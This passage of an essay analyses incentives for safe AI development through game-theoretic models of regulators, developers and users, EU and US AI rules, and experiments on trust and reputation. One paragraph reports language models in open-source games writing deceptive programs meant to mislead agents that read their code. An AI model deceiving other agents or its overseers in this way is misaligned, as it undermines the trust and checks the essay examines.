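If every user adopts, this comes to 3z − 1, so more than a third of regulators must enforce before safety pays. If only half of users adopt, more than two thirds must enforce. If a third of users or fewer adopt, even full enforcement isn't enough, because regulators in this game punish only developers whose systems somebody uses.

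The income from sales, b_P, cancels out of the formula. A safe developer sells exactly as much as an unsafe one, because each user meets one developer and can only accept or reject its system. Customers can't reward safety by switching, so punishment is the only incentive for safety. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that real users would choose between systems. If that choice gave safe developers extra income of 0.4 (an invented figure), the share of regulators who must enforce would fall from a third to a fifth.

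In the basic game, regulators have no reason to enforce at all. They earn the same income whenever a user adopts, whatever they did themselves. Enforcement costs them c_R, and punishing an unsafe developer costs a further v. If y is the share of developers that are safe, a regulator who enforces compares with one who doesn't as follows:

−c_R − x(1 − y)v

Regulators who cut corners always do better than those who don't, so the others copy them. Heavier punishments for developers don't help, because soon no regulators are left who will impose them. Developers then stop paying for safety. Users adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them, and otherwise adopt no AI.

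One remedy is to pay regulators a reward, r, for each unsafe developer they catch. Their gain from enforcing becomes −c_R + x(1 − y)(r − v), where c_R is the cost of enforcement, x is the share of users who adopt the technology, y is the share of developers who are safe, and v is the cost of punishing. In one set of simulations, c_R is 0.5 and r exceeds v by 1.5. If all users adopt, regulators then gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Below that level, they catch too few offenders to cover their costs, so they stop enforcing. Developers become unsafe again, and regulators resume enforcement. In some simulations this cycle never ends, and in others users never adopt the technology.

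The other remedy relies on users who adopt only if the regulator has a good record. A lax regulator now loses its income, b_R, so the gain from enforcing is:

−c_R + b_R·x + x(1 − y)(r − v)

The new term, b_R·x, doesn't shrink as developers become safer. With an income of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, a regulator earns more from enforcement than it spends once more than one user in eight adopts on this condition, even if no unsafe developers are left. Trust, enforcement and safe development can then spread together. But if enforcement costs 5, more than a regulator's income, conditional trust isn't enough. It can even make users worse off, because they turn down imperfect systems that would have been useful.

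This remedy requires users to know which regulators do their job. A bank could find out before it buys an AI system, but most people who download a chatbot won't. The remedy also assumes that regulators lose income when users distrust them. That may be true of private auditors, but a public agency's budget may not depend on how many people use AI. Few other models could test these results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing models of AI development for neglecting users' trust.

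### Language models in the three roles

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the same game in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025). They described the rules and payoffs in a prompt and assigned one agent to each role. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all three roles in some games, and Mistral Large played them in others. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and games lasted either one round or ten.

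In the one-round games, letting users take the regulator's record into account had opposite effects on the two models' agents. GPT-4o's agents became more trusting and more compliant, roughly as the theory predicts when enforcement costs little. Mistral Large's agents mostly chose trust, safety and enforcement when users lacked this information, but when users had it, most games ended with no adoption, unsafe development and no enforcement.

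In the ten-round games, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while the users it played showed little trust throughout. Mistral Large's agents became less cooperative at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave some agents personalities, such as a strict regulator or a risk-averse user, in one-round games with conditional trust. Most of these games ended badly with both models.

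The experiment is better evidence about these two models, which are now old, than about regulation. A result that reverses when the model changes can't be a reliable guide to how people or agencies would behave. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the agents mix the payoffs they are given with attitudes from their training data, including distrust of institutions. GPT-4o's regulators did enforce more often when the reward for catching unsafe developers was higher, as the theory predicts. The researchers also note that compliance might become a selling point and so recover part of its cost, but their game, like the original, leaves this out.

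### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators a way to impose all three effects. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

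The worked example fits these fines. Suppose a large developer would save 1% of its turnover each year by neglecting safety (an invented figure). With a maximum fine of 3%, c_P is 1 and u is 3, so compliance is cheaper only if the developer expects the full fine more often than one year in three. Exclusion from the market is a much stronger threat. If the developer makes a fifth of its sales in Europe and would lose them for a year, a yearly chance of exclusion just over 5% is enough to make compliance cheaper.

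Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign at all. Developers can comply in other ways, but then they have to work out for themselves how to satisfy the AI Office.

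The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published proper summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Companies that had cooperated avoided these requests, which is a small reward for compliance.

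Another set of requests, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Developers that have signed the Code can still receive such questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents, including how these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Meanwhile, campaigners and researchers were urging EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The AI Office doesn't appear to have fined or excluded any developer of a general-purpose model so far.

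Requests for information are a normal first step, so they aren't yet a sign of weakness. But punishing a large American company could harm the EU, which is the cost v in the game. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

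The AI Office has at least made violations easier to find. It has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### American state laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act relies more on disclosure than on large penalties. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must register with the state, publish a safety framework and regularly summarise the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If someone is in imminent danger of death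 or serious injury, developers must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic earned $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Either fine is almost certainly smaller than the cost of a serious safety programme. In the formula, u is then smaller than c_P, and safety doesn't pay even if every regulator enforces the rules. Fines for repeated violations could add up, but a company that considers only the fines has little reason to fear the law.

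A careful developer may gain more from what the law reveals about its rivals. Customers and insurers will be able to compare published frameworks. The public can report suspected incidents, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These measures should make detection more accurate. But the state also has to punish developers that hide incidents, or those that report them honestly will look worse.

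New York can't enforce these duties until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It opened the registration portal on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A state spokesperson wouldn't explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

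Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and adds independent compliance audits. These would give compliant developers an outside report to show customers and require the others to fix their problems or risk exposure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. Preparing for one of these laws does much of the work for the others, so together they favour companies that started early. The differences between them still add paperwork, which large companies can handle more easily.

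Two other California bills would reward careful developers more indirectly. An early version of SB 813, introduced in 2025, let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers. A certified developer could use its certificate as a defence if sued over injury or property damage. This would reward careful developers without relying on regulators to catch careless ones. However, the certifiers would resemble the regulators in the game if they earned the same fee for a careless inspection as for a thorough one. The state would have to be willing to withdraw approval from lax certifiers.

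As introduced, AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Developers would gain nothing from it directly, but it might make an honest developer's audit more believable. Neither bill had become law when 2026 began, and new California laws normally take effect the following January, so the state could not enforce either in 2026.

### The White House Accord

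The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results.

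The companies have since promised, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that keeps its promises gets no licence, contract or legal protection unavailable to companies outside the Accord, and it has to pay for the auditor. It may win some trust from customers and officials, and signatories get to discuss with the government how to carry out the Accord. Even signatories that do the minimum get these benefits, unless the auditors' findings become public.

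Existing law might give the promises some force. Baker Botts reports that the FTC is investigating several AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. In principle, a company that advertises a commitment to outside audits and then skips them could face a charge of deceiving customers. This would help signatories that keep their promises, but it would also give companies that expect to break theirs a reason not to sign.

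## How cooperation partners select for trustworthiness

Most promises between business partners are nearly as hard to enforce as the White House Accord, because lawsuits are expensive and victims often can't prove they were cheated. People protect themselves by choosing carefully whom they work with, and this partner choice can make trustworthiness an advantage.

A shop owner wants to open a branch in a distant town, where the manager could steal from her with no risk of getting caught. An honest manager would make them both richer. But a manager who cares only about money will steal as soon as he has the job, whatever he promised beforehand, and the owner knows it. So she doesn't open the branch, and he misses out on a good job because he would be free to cheat.

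Frank (1987) argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a conscience can solve this problem. Someone who blushes when he lies will sometimes embarrass himself, but if people know he blushes, he gains a lot in situations that require trust. Frank extended the argument to other emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt can keep people honest when a cool calculation would favour cheating. Anger can make them punish a cheat even when revenge does them more harm than good, so others are less likely to cheat them.

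The honest sellers in Klein and Leffler's model behave well to protect their future sales. The branch manager has no such incentive, because he could steal without ever being discovered. A purely calculating manager would steal, so the owner is better off with one who has a real conscience than with one who behaves well only when he might be caught. Hendrycks's looser agent would lose the job to the strict one, but only if the owner can tell them apart.

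### Why honest people and cheats coexist

In Frank's example of a two-person joint venture, two honest partners earn 4 each and two cheats earn 2 each. When an honest person works with a cheat, the cheat gets 6 and the honest person gets 0.

If everyone could recognise cheats at a glance, honest people would work only with each other and earn 4 each. Cheats would have to work with each other, earning 2 each, and would die out. If nobody could recognise cheats, partners would meet at random. Honest people would then earn 4h on average, where h is the honest share of the population, and cheats would earn 6h + 2(1 − h), which is 4h + 2. Cheats would always earn 2 more, so honesty would disappear.

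In the more realistic case, an honest person can pay 1 to find out who else is honest. Paying guarantees an honest partner and earnings of 4 − 1 = 3, while an honest person who doesn't pay earns 4h on average, where h is the share of people who are honest. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when 4h < 3, or when fewer than 75% of people are honest.

| Honest share | Honest person who doesn't check | Honest person who checks | Better choice | Cheats then earn |
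|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 | Check | 2 |
| 74% | 2.96 | 3 | Check | 2 |
| 76% | 3.04 | 3 | Don't check | 5.04 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3 | Don't check | 5.6 |

When less than 75% of the population is honest, honest people check their partners and earn more than cheats, so their share grows. Above 75%, they stop checking and cheats earn more. The population therefore stays close to 75% honest. Around that point, cheats earn about 5 when nobody checks and 2 when everybody does, while honest people earn about 3 in either case. Cheats therefore earn as much as honest people if they go unchecked roughly a third of the time.

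In this model, honest people do better than cheats only while fewer than 75% of people are honest. Once the population has settled, honesty survives but has no net advantage. Honest people then earn 1 less than they would in a world without cheats, because they either spend it on checking partners or lose it to cheats they failed to check.

The share of honest people at which the population settles depends on the cost of checking. It is 95% at a cost of 0.2 and 60% at a cost of 1.6. Above a cost of 2, honest people who check earn less than cheats earn from each other, and honesty dies out. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short account of Frank's theory, reaches the same general conclusion that there are more cheats when detection costs more.

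### Can people recognise a conscience?

Friedman argues in *The Rational Bully* that most of us are bad liars, so the easiest way to seem honest is to be honest. But he adds that if everyone were honest, employers would stop checking, and a moderately competent liar could collect an honest worker's higher wages and steal as well.

Collins is less sure that faking is hard, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may do badly because people eventually find them out, in which case reputation matters more than blushing. Binmore (2006) is more dismissive. The idea that people can reliably reveal their intentions through involuntary facial expressions gives him a "weary sense of déjà vu", because he had already met it in Frank's book and in the work of the philosopher David Gauthier.

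Their doubts make evolutionary sense, because natural selection should improve liars as well as lie detectors. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes this as an arms race. It could end in a standoff or with one side ahead, and we can't tell which from theory alone.

Frank tested the idea with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Strangers talked in small groups and then played a one-off *prisoner's dilemma*, a game like the joint venture, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Before learning the results, they predicted what each of the others had done. Overall, about 74% of players cooperated and 26% cheated. Among players expected to cooperate, 81% did, and among those expected to cheat, 57% did, more than twice the overall rate.

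Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the main parts of the experiment in three new studies and reanalysed all the known replications. They confirmed that people predict each other's choices better than chance. Unlike in many other studies of social judgement, the players knew that the game was coming, so cheats had a reason to hide their intentions.

The 1993 figures imply that players did better than chance, recognising about 89% of cooperators, but also mistook about 60% of cheats for cooperators. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a detection accuracy of about 0.3, though the experimenters didn't report this figure. If people miss that many cheats, honesty might not be an advantage.

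### What happens when motives are hidden

Economists have studied this question with models in which motives evolve. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the method in 1992, and Güth and Hartmut Kliemt applied it to trust and moral attitudes in 1994. People in these models choose what they prefer, but they may care about avoiding guilt as well as making money. The preferences that earn the most money then spread, so guilt spreads only if people who feel it earn more, even though they aren't thinking about profit when they feel it.

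A simple trust game, using Frank's payoffs, which I have given it for comparison, illustrates the consequences. An investor can decline to deal with a manager, and then both get 2. If she invests, an honest manager shares the proceeds and both get 4, while a dishonest one takes 6 and leaves her with nothing.

When investors can see managers' motives, they invest only with honest managers. Honest managers then earn 4 and dishonest ones earn 2, so the honest share grows. When motives are hidden, an investor deals with any manager as long as more than half of them are honest, because her average return is then above 2. Dishonest managers now earn 6 while honest ones earn 4, so the honest share falls. Once it drops below half, nobody invests and every manager earns 2. Some managers may stay honest because they no longer earn less than dishonest ones, but there are no deals in which their honesty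 could help.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved more general results in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, which roughly means that no other way of playing would give them a higher average payoff. If they can't, a stable outcome has to be a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could earn more by changing only their own behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players cheat. For most of the outcomes they studied, the results still held when preferences were almost completely visible or almost completely hidden, though a small chance of seeing another player's preferences could make some inefficient outcomes unstable.

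Most real cases fall between these extremes, and the trust game can show roughly how much recognition is needed. Call the chance that an investor accepts an honest manager α, and the chance that she mistakenly accepts a dishonest one β. Average earnings are then:

honest manager: 2 + 2α
dishonest manager: 2 + 4β

Honesty pays if α is more than twice β. With the rates from the 1993 experiment, honest managers would earn 3.8 and dishonest ones 4.4. So under these payoffs, judging people after a short conversation wouldn't make honesty pay, even though the judgements are much more accurate than guesses.

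I think this partly supports Binmore. Frank was right that people can detect something, but in a business where cheating pays this well, investors would need better evidence than the manager's face. They could get it by knowing the manager longer or by asking people who have dealt with them before.

### How much people need to know about each other's record

Records of past behaviour can support cooperation even between people who will never meet again. In this kind of cooperation, called *indirect reciprocity*, a helper gets nothing back from the person she helped, but others who hear about it are more willing to help her. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out when this benefits the helper.

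Say that helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b, which is larger. People help anyone unless they know that the person has refused to help others. If q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation, each type does as follows over one turn as a helper and one as a recipient:

helper: b − c
refuser: (1 − q)b

The refuser saves c but receives help only from people who don't know about the refusals. Helping pays when b − c is larger than (1 − q)b, which simplifies to:

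q > c/b

Nowak and Sigmund's condition is that the share of reputations people know must exceed c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If b is ten times c, people need to know more than one reputation in ten. The same formula applies to Frank's joint venture, where an honest partner gives up 2 and adds 4 to the other person's earnings, so c/b is one half and people need to know more than half of the reputations. Nowak and Sigmund compare their condition with Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that an animal gains, in evolutionary terms, from helping another only if their relatedness exceeds c/b.

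They also ran computer simulations with 100 players, in which helping gave the recipient a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.1 to the helper. Everyone could see everyone else's *image score*, which rose by one when a player helped and fell by one when a player refused. In each generation the computer picked 125 pairs at random, and players left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations the only remaining strategy was to help anyone with a score of zero or more. Players very rarely met the same partner twice, so they couldn't have been returning favours directly.

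Cooperation didn't last when the simulation included occasional mutations. Discriminating helpers kept cheats out, but then players who helped everyone spread by chance, since there were few cheats to exploit them. Once these players were common enough, cheats came back, and discriminating helpers had to beat them again. Nowak and Sigmund found that frequent invasions by cheats make cooperation more robust, because enough discriminating helpers remain to resist them.

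Part of the trouble is that the scoring system lowers a player's score for any refusal, even a refusal to help a cheat, so punishing cheats damages the punisher's own reputation. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) show how serious this can be when a record contains only a player's own actions and nothing about their partners. In Nowak and Sigmund's game, a player who helps gives up the same payoff and earns the same credit whoever receives the help. A player who strictly prefers to help good partners must then also prefer to help bad ones, so nobody has a firm reason to treat them differently.

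Clark and colleagues found that such records can sustain cooperation if a player loses sufficiently more by being honest with a cheat than with an honest partner. Players then keep their good standing until they have cheated a certain number of times. Some tolerance makes sense because even a decent player will sometimes have cheated in self-defence. But the system fails altogether if players can erase their records.

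*Words are not Wind* (2023) has a different solution, in which players make public agreements before they play. A player agrees to cooperate only with people she trusts, and others judge her conduct only when there was an agreement, so she can refuse to deal with a cheat, or even cheat him, without losing anyone's trust. People do something similar when they marry or sign a contract in front of witnesses, because they choose one partner to make a promise to and let everyone else see whether they keep it.

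### Competing to be chosen

In these simulations, agents meet at random. The biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein argued in the 1990s that animals often choose their partners, and that supply and demand in such *biological markets* affect how well each side has to treat the other. Cleaner wrasse are small fish that eat parasites off larger fish, their clients, but prefer to eat the clients' protective mucus. They tend to serve clients that can swim to another cleaner before those that live nearby and have nowhere else to go.

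Noë and colleagues also tested the idea in wild vervet monkeys. They trained one low-ranking female in a group to open a food container that the others couldn't. The other monkeys then groomed her more relative to the grooming she gave them. When the researchers gave a second female the same ability, the first one lost part of her gain. The monkeys seem to have traded grooming for access to food on terms that depended on the number of suppliers, which is good evidence for a market. But access to food is much easier to recognise than trustworthiness.

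If good partners are in demand, individuals may try to outdo each other in generosity. Gilbert Roberts called this *competitive altruism* in 1998. A generous individual helps others while potential partners are watching, and a better partnership later makes up for what the individual gave.

Generosity may also signal qualities other than goodwill. Gintis et al. (2001) model helping a group as a signal of the helper's underlying quality, such as strength or skill. The signal is believable if helping is sufficiently harder for low-quality individuals than for high-quality ones. Helping can spread even if it starts out rare, as long as high-quality individuals are neither too common nor too rare. A company that gives generously to charity may likewise be showing that it has plenty of money, which doesn't prove to a potential partner that it will keep its contracts.

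In a partner-choice experiment published in 2011, David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis placed 785 people in 40 networks of about 20. In each round, a player could pay 50 units per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or pay nothing. In some networks the connections never changed, and in others the researchers shuffled them at random. In the rest, players could sometimes make or break a connection after learning how the other person had behaved.

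Cooperation declined in the fixed and shuffled networks, and also where only 10% of pairs could change their connection each round. It stayed high where 30% could, because players dropped cheats and connected with cooperators. Partner choice seems to sustain cooperation only when people can change partners often enough, because otherwise a cheat has time to profit from them.

A cooperator with ten cooperating neighbours earns 500 a round, and a cheat earns the same with only five. Others must therefore cut more than half of a cheat's links to cooperators to make cheating less profitable than cooperating. This threshold is again the ratio c/b, but here others exclude cheats instead of refusing to help them.

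In a 2010 study by Karolina Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts, participants contributed to a shared fund and then picked partners for a second game. Those who had given more received more offers and played more paired games, and their gains from better partners outweighed the cost of their generosity. This is probably the most direct evidence that partner choice can turn a cost into a profit, but the second game came straight afterwards and everyone knew exactly who had given what. Generous people would earn less from a reputation that took years to build and that some partners never heard about.

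### Programs that can read each other

Artificial agents might solve the problem of hidden motives in a way that people can't, by letting others inspect their code. In the game Moshe Tennenholtz describes in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other before it acts. One simple program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 4 under Frank's payoffs. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program cheats and the player who switched earns at most 2, so neither has a reason to change.

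Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, studied a related case in which players imitate successful strategies and can tell beforehand how an opponent will behave. In their model, a strategy that beats every other in pairwise contests is sure to win in the long run. Tennenholtz's program comes close to being such a strategy, because it never earns less than its opponent and does well against its own copies.

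Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will cheat each other if one has an extra space in its text, even if they behave identically. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues removed this problem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, a theorem in logic by Martin Löb guarantees that two such programs find the proof, even if they aren't copies.

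Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler version in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). The program usually simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent would do. But the opponent may be simulating it in turn, so to prevent an endless loop, the program sometimes cooperates without running a simulation, for instance 10% of the time. Two such programs always cooperate and earn 4 each. A program that always cheats gets 6 in a tenth of its encounters with such a program and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.4.

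These results require that another program can work out what an agent will do from its code, which present AI systems don't allow. An outsider with a complete copy of a neural network could run it on many test cases, but couldn't prove how it would behave in a new one. Two agents built on the same model can predict each other somewhat better, because each has good evidence of how the other tends to react, but their owners may have given them different instructions.

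Language models can also write short, readable programs to play games for them. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tried this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Some of the programs cooperated, some pursued the highest payoff, and others were deceptive. An agent that knows others will read its code can write it to mislead them, so readers need to understand the code as well as have access to it.

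### Reputation among language-model agents

Other experiments give language-model agents records of past behavior instead of code. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a version of Nowak and Sigmund's game. An agent could give some of its resources to another agent, which received twice the amount given. The giver had some information about how the recipient had treated others. After each generation, the richest half survived, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies.

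Every agent within a group ran on the same model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations and ended with the highest average earnings, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also pay to punish others, Claude's groups earned still more, but the other two models' groups didn't benefit. Results varied considerably between runs, and all three models are now old, so the ranking is of little use today.

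The more cooperative groups clearly earned more. But competition favours generosity only if generous agents earn more than stingy ones in the same group, and the group earnings don't show whether they did. Generosity increased in Claude's groups even though only the richest agents survived, which is some indirect evidence that it wasn't a handicap. But the new agents may also have become more generous because of how the model interpreted the advice it received.

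*Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to partner choice. Its language-model agents rated each other, passed on gossip, and decided whom to stay connected to. Cooperation lasted longer with this system than without it. Cooperative agents formed clusters, and exploitative agents became isolated, much like the cheats in Rand's networks. The agents also preferred to share good news about each other, which could be a problem if partners most need to hear the bad news.

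A fair test would put honest and exploitative agents built on the same model into one population and compare their earnings after subtracting any cost of honesty. It should also let the owner of an exploitative agent shut it down and restart it under a new name, as real companies could do within seconds. Clark and colleagues' result on erasable records would then apply, and reputation might stop working altogether. Potential partners could respond by trusting new agents with very little at first, as eBay buyers do with new sellers, or by keeping each agent's record under the name of the company that runs it.

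## How the advantage changes as more competitors become trustworthy

A trustworthy competitor that does well attracts imitators, and its advantage usually shrinks as they catch up, because buyers have more trustworthy sellers to choose from and less reason to check any of them. But some rewards for trustworthiness grow as it spreads, and these can sustain it after the original advantage has gone.

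### More careful sellers, a smaller premium

Suppose 100 people buy a product each year, and 30 of them would pay up to $10 extra for a careful version that costs $4 more to make. Each firm can serve ten people. The first three firms to become careful can each charge the full $10 extra and earn $6 more per sale than their careless rivals. When a fourth firm becomes careful, the four can serve 40 people but only 30 want the careful version, so they undercut each other until the extra charge is close to $4. They then earn about as much as careless firms, and a fifth firm has no reason to join them.

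If buyers can't see which version they are getting, the extra price also has to include Klein and Leffler's reputation premium. If that premium is 50 cents, competition can push the extra price no lower than $4.50. As in Shapiro's model, the premium only repays a firm for building its reputation, so careful firms end up no better off than careless ones. But an established careful firm that cheated would lose 50 cents on every future sale, so it can still be worse off if it stops being careful.

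### Buyers stop checking

A seller who cheats loses future sales only if buyers notice, and noticing takes effort. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who decide how often to check. It defines trust as checking less often, which an outsider can measure.

In their game, a user and a developer meet for r rounds. The developer earns b in each round that the user adopts its system. A safe developer pays c per round, while an unsafe one pays no c but loses v in each round that its system is used. Unlike in Alalawi and colleagues' three-party game, regulators aren't players here, so v is best read as an average fine that already accounts for the chance of escaping it.

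Some users always adopt the system without checking it, and others never adopt it. A third kind checks every round and adopts only if the system was safe in the previous round. The other two kinds start the same way but later check less often. One checks only occasionally after several safe rounds in a row, and the other stops adopting after several unsafe rounds and then checks only occasionally.

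An unsafe developer sells to a blind adopter in every round. It sells to a user who checks only once, because that user leaves after the first bad experience. Averaged over all the rounds, it earns b − v from a blind adopter and (b − v)/r from a checker, while a safe developer earns b − c from either. If everyone at least tries the technology and a share s of users check, safety therefore earns more when:

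s > (c − v) / [(b − v)(1 − 1/r)]

This threshold follows from the payoff table in *Trust or Check?*. Without a fine, it simplifies to (c/b)/(1 − 1/r). In every row below, safety costs a fifth of revenue.

| Rounds | Fine | Unsafe systems that each check catches | Share of users who must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | All | 22% |
| 2 | None | All | 40% |
| 10 | A tenth of revenue | All | 12% |
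| 10 | None | One in five | 36% |
| 10 | None | One in twenty | Even 100% isn't enough |

The paper assumes that checks never miss, but the last two rows allow for misses. If a check catches an unsafe system one time in five, the unsafe developer sells to a user who checks for about four and a half of the ten rounds instead of one. If it catches one in twenty, the developer sells for about eight rounds and does better by cheating even when every user checks. So when a quality is hard to judge, having more users check can't make up for poor tests.

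Where tests are good, developers behave well as long as at least 22% of users check them. Users have no reason to stay above that threshold, though. When every developer is safe, blind adopters and checkers get the same product, but the checkers have also paid for the checks. Users copy whoever is doing better, so blind adoption spreads. Once the share of checkers drops below 22%, an unsafe developer starts to earn more than its safe rivals. Others copy it, users get hurt, and checking becomes worthwhile again. A similar balance keeps the honest share near 75% in Frank's model.

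The more a check costs, the larger the share of developers that must be unsafe before users return to checking. In the paper's simulations, a safe system is worth 4 per round to a user, and an unsafe one does 0.8 of harm. If each check costs 0.1, a user who checks every round does better than one who adopts without checking once 14% of developers are unsafe. At a cost of 0.5, the threshold is 69%. At a cost of 1, checking every round never does better, because the check costs more than the harm it prevents.

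The simulation results roughly matched this expectation. When the cost of checking was low, developers quickly became safe. At a cost of 0.5, the share of safe developers swung repeatedly between high and low. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted the technology without checking, developers took advantage of them, and users then gave up on it.

The good result with cheap checks may not last. The fine in these simulations was only a fifth of the cost of safety, and blind adopters still did slightly better than checkers once developers were safe. Unless checks are free, users should eventually drift back towards blind adoption, though slowly if checks cost very little.

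### Why a large fine isn't enough

Three simple outcomes can last in the mathematical version of the model.

| Outcome | When it can last |
|---|---|
| Developers are safe and everyone adopts | The fine is larger than the cost of safety |
| Developers are unsafe and everyone adopts | The fine is smaller than the cost of safety, and even unsafe systems do users some good |
| Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts | Unsafe systems harm users, whatever the fine |

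If people already use the technology, a fine larger than the cost of safety keeps developers building safe systems, even if no user ever checks them. But fines alone can't revive a market that has lost its users because, as in Alalawi and colleagues' game, they apply only to systems that somebody uses. Without users, developers who pay for safety get nothing in return.

Checkers make this trap easier to escape. Suppose revenue is 10 per user, safety costs 2 and the fine is 4. If all adopters are blind, at least half of all users must adopt before safety pays. If they are all checkers, about 21% is enough, because an unsafe developer makes only one sale to each of them.

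Users who check are also more willing to adopt early, since an unsafe system hurts them for one round instead of ten. In the simulated market, a user who adopts without checking gains on average only if more than 17% of developers are safe. For a user who checks every round, that threshold is 4% if each check costs 0.1 and 26% if it costs 1, so expensive checks remove this benefit as well.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned from their own experience instead of copying others, and who sometimes tried a strategy at random. When they experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers stayed safe even at a checking cost of 2. When they learned quickly and hardly ever experimented, safe development had disappeared by the time the checking cost reached 1. Occasional random checks seem to keep users in the habit of checking, much as occasional cheats kept discriminating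 helpers from dying out in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations.

In this model, users who catch an unsafe developer go without. In a real market, many would switch to a safe rival, which would reward safety directly and lower the threshold. Real users can also share what they learn. Bashir and colleagues recommend accessible audits and independent evaluations to make checking cheaper. A single published audit can inform thousands of customers, though each would still prefer that someone else pay for it.

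### When one competitor's conduct affects them all

Competitors may be willing to pay for checks if a scandal at one of them hurts the rest. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993; final version 1996) studies groups whose members have both individual and shared reputations. Outsiders know a little about each member and fill in the gaps with what they know about the group.

In his main example, an employer can give a worker an important task or a minor one, where cheating does less damage. Some workers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest do whatever benefits them most. The employer sometimes learns that a worker has cheated before, but often she doesn't.

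Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of workers are always honest, 20% always cheat and 60% do whatever benefits them most. In any period, an employer has an even chance of learning about a worker's past cheating, and a worker has a 90% chance of staying for another period. If the 60% behave honestly, about 88% of the workers who appear to have a clean record are trustworthy. If the 60% cheat, only 31% are. An employer who wants at least an even chance of honesty will therefore give the important task to a worker with an apparently clean record if the 60% behave honestly, but not if they cheat.

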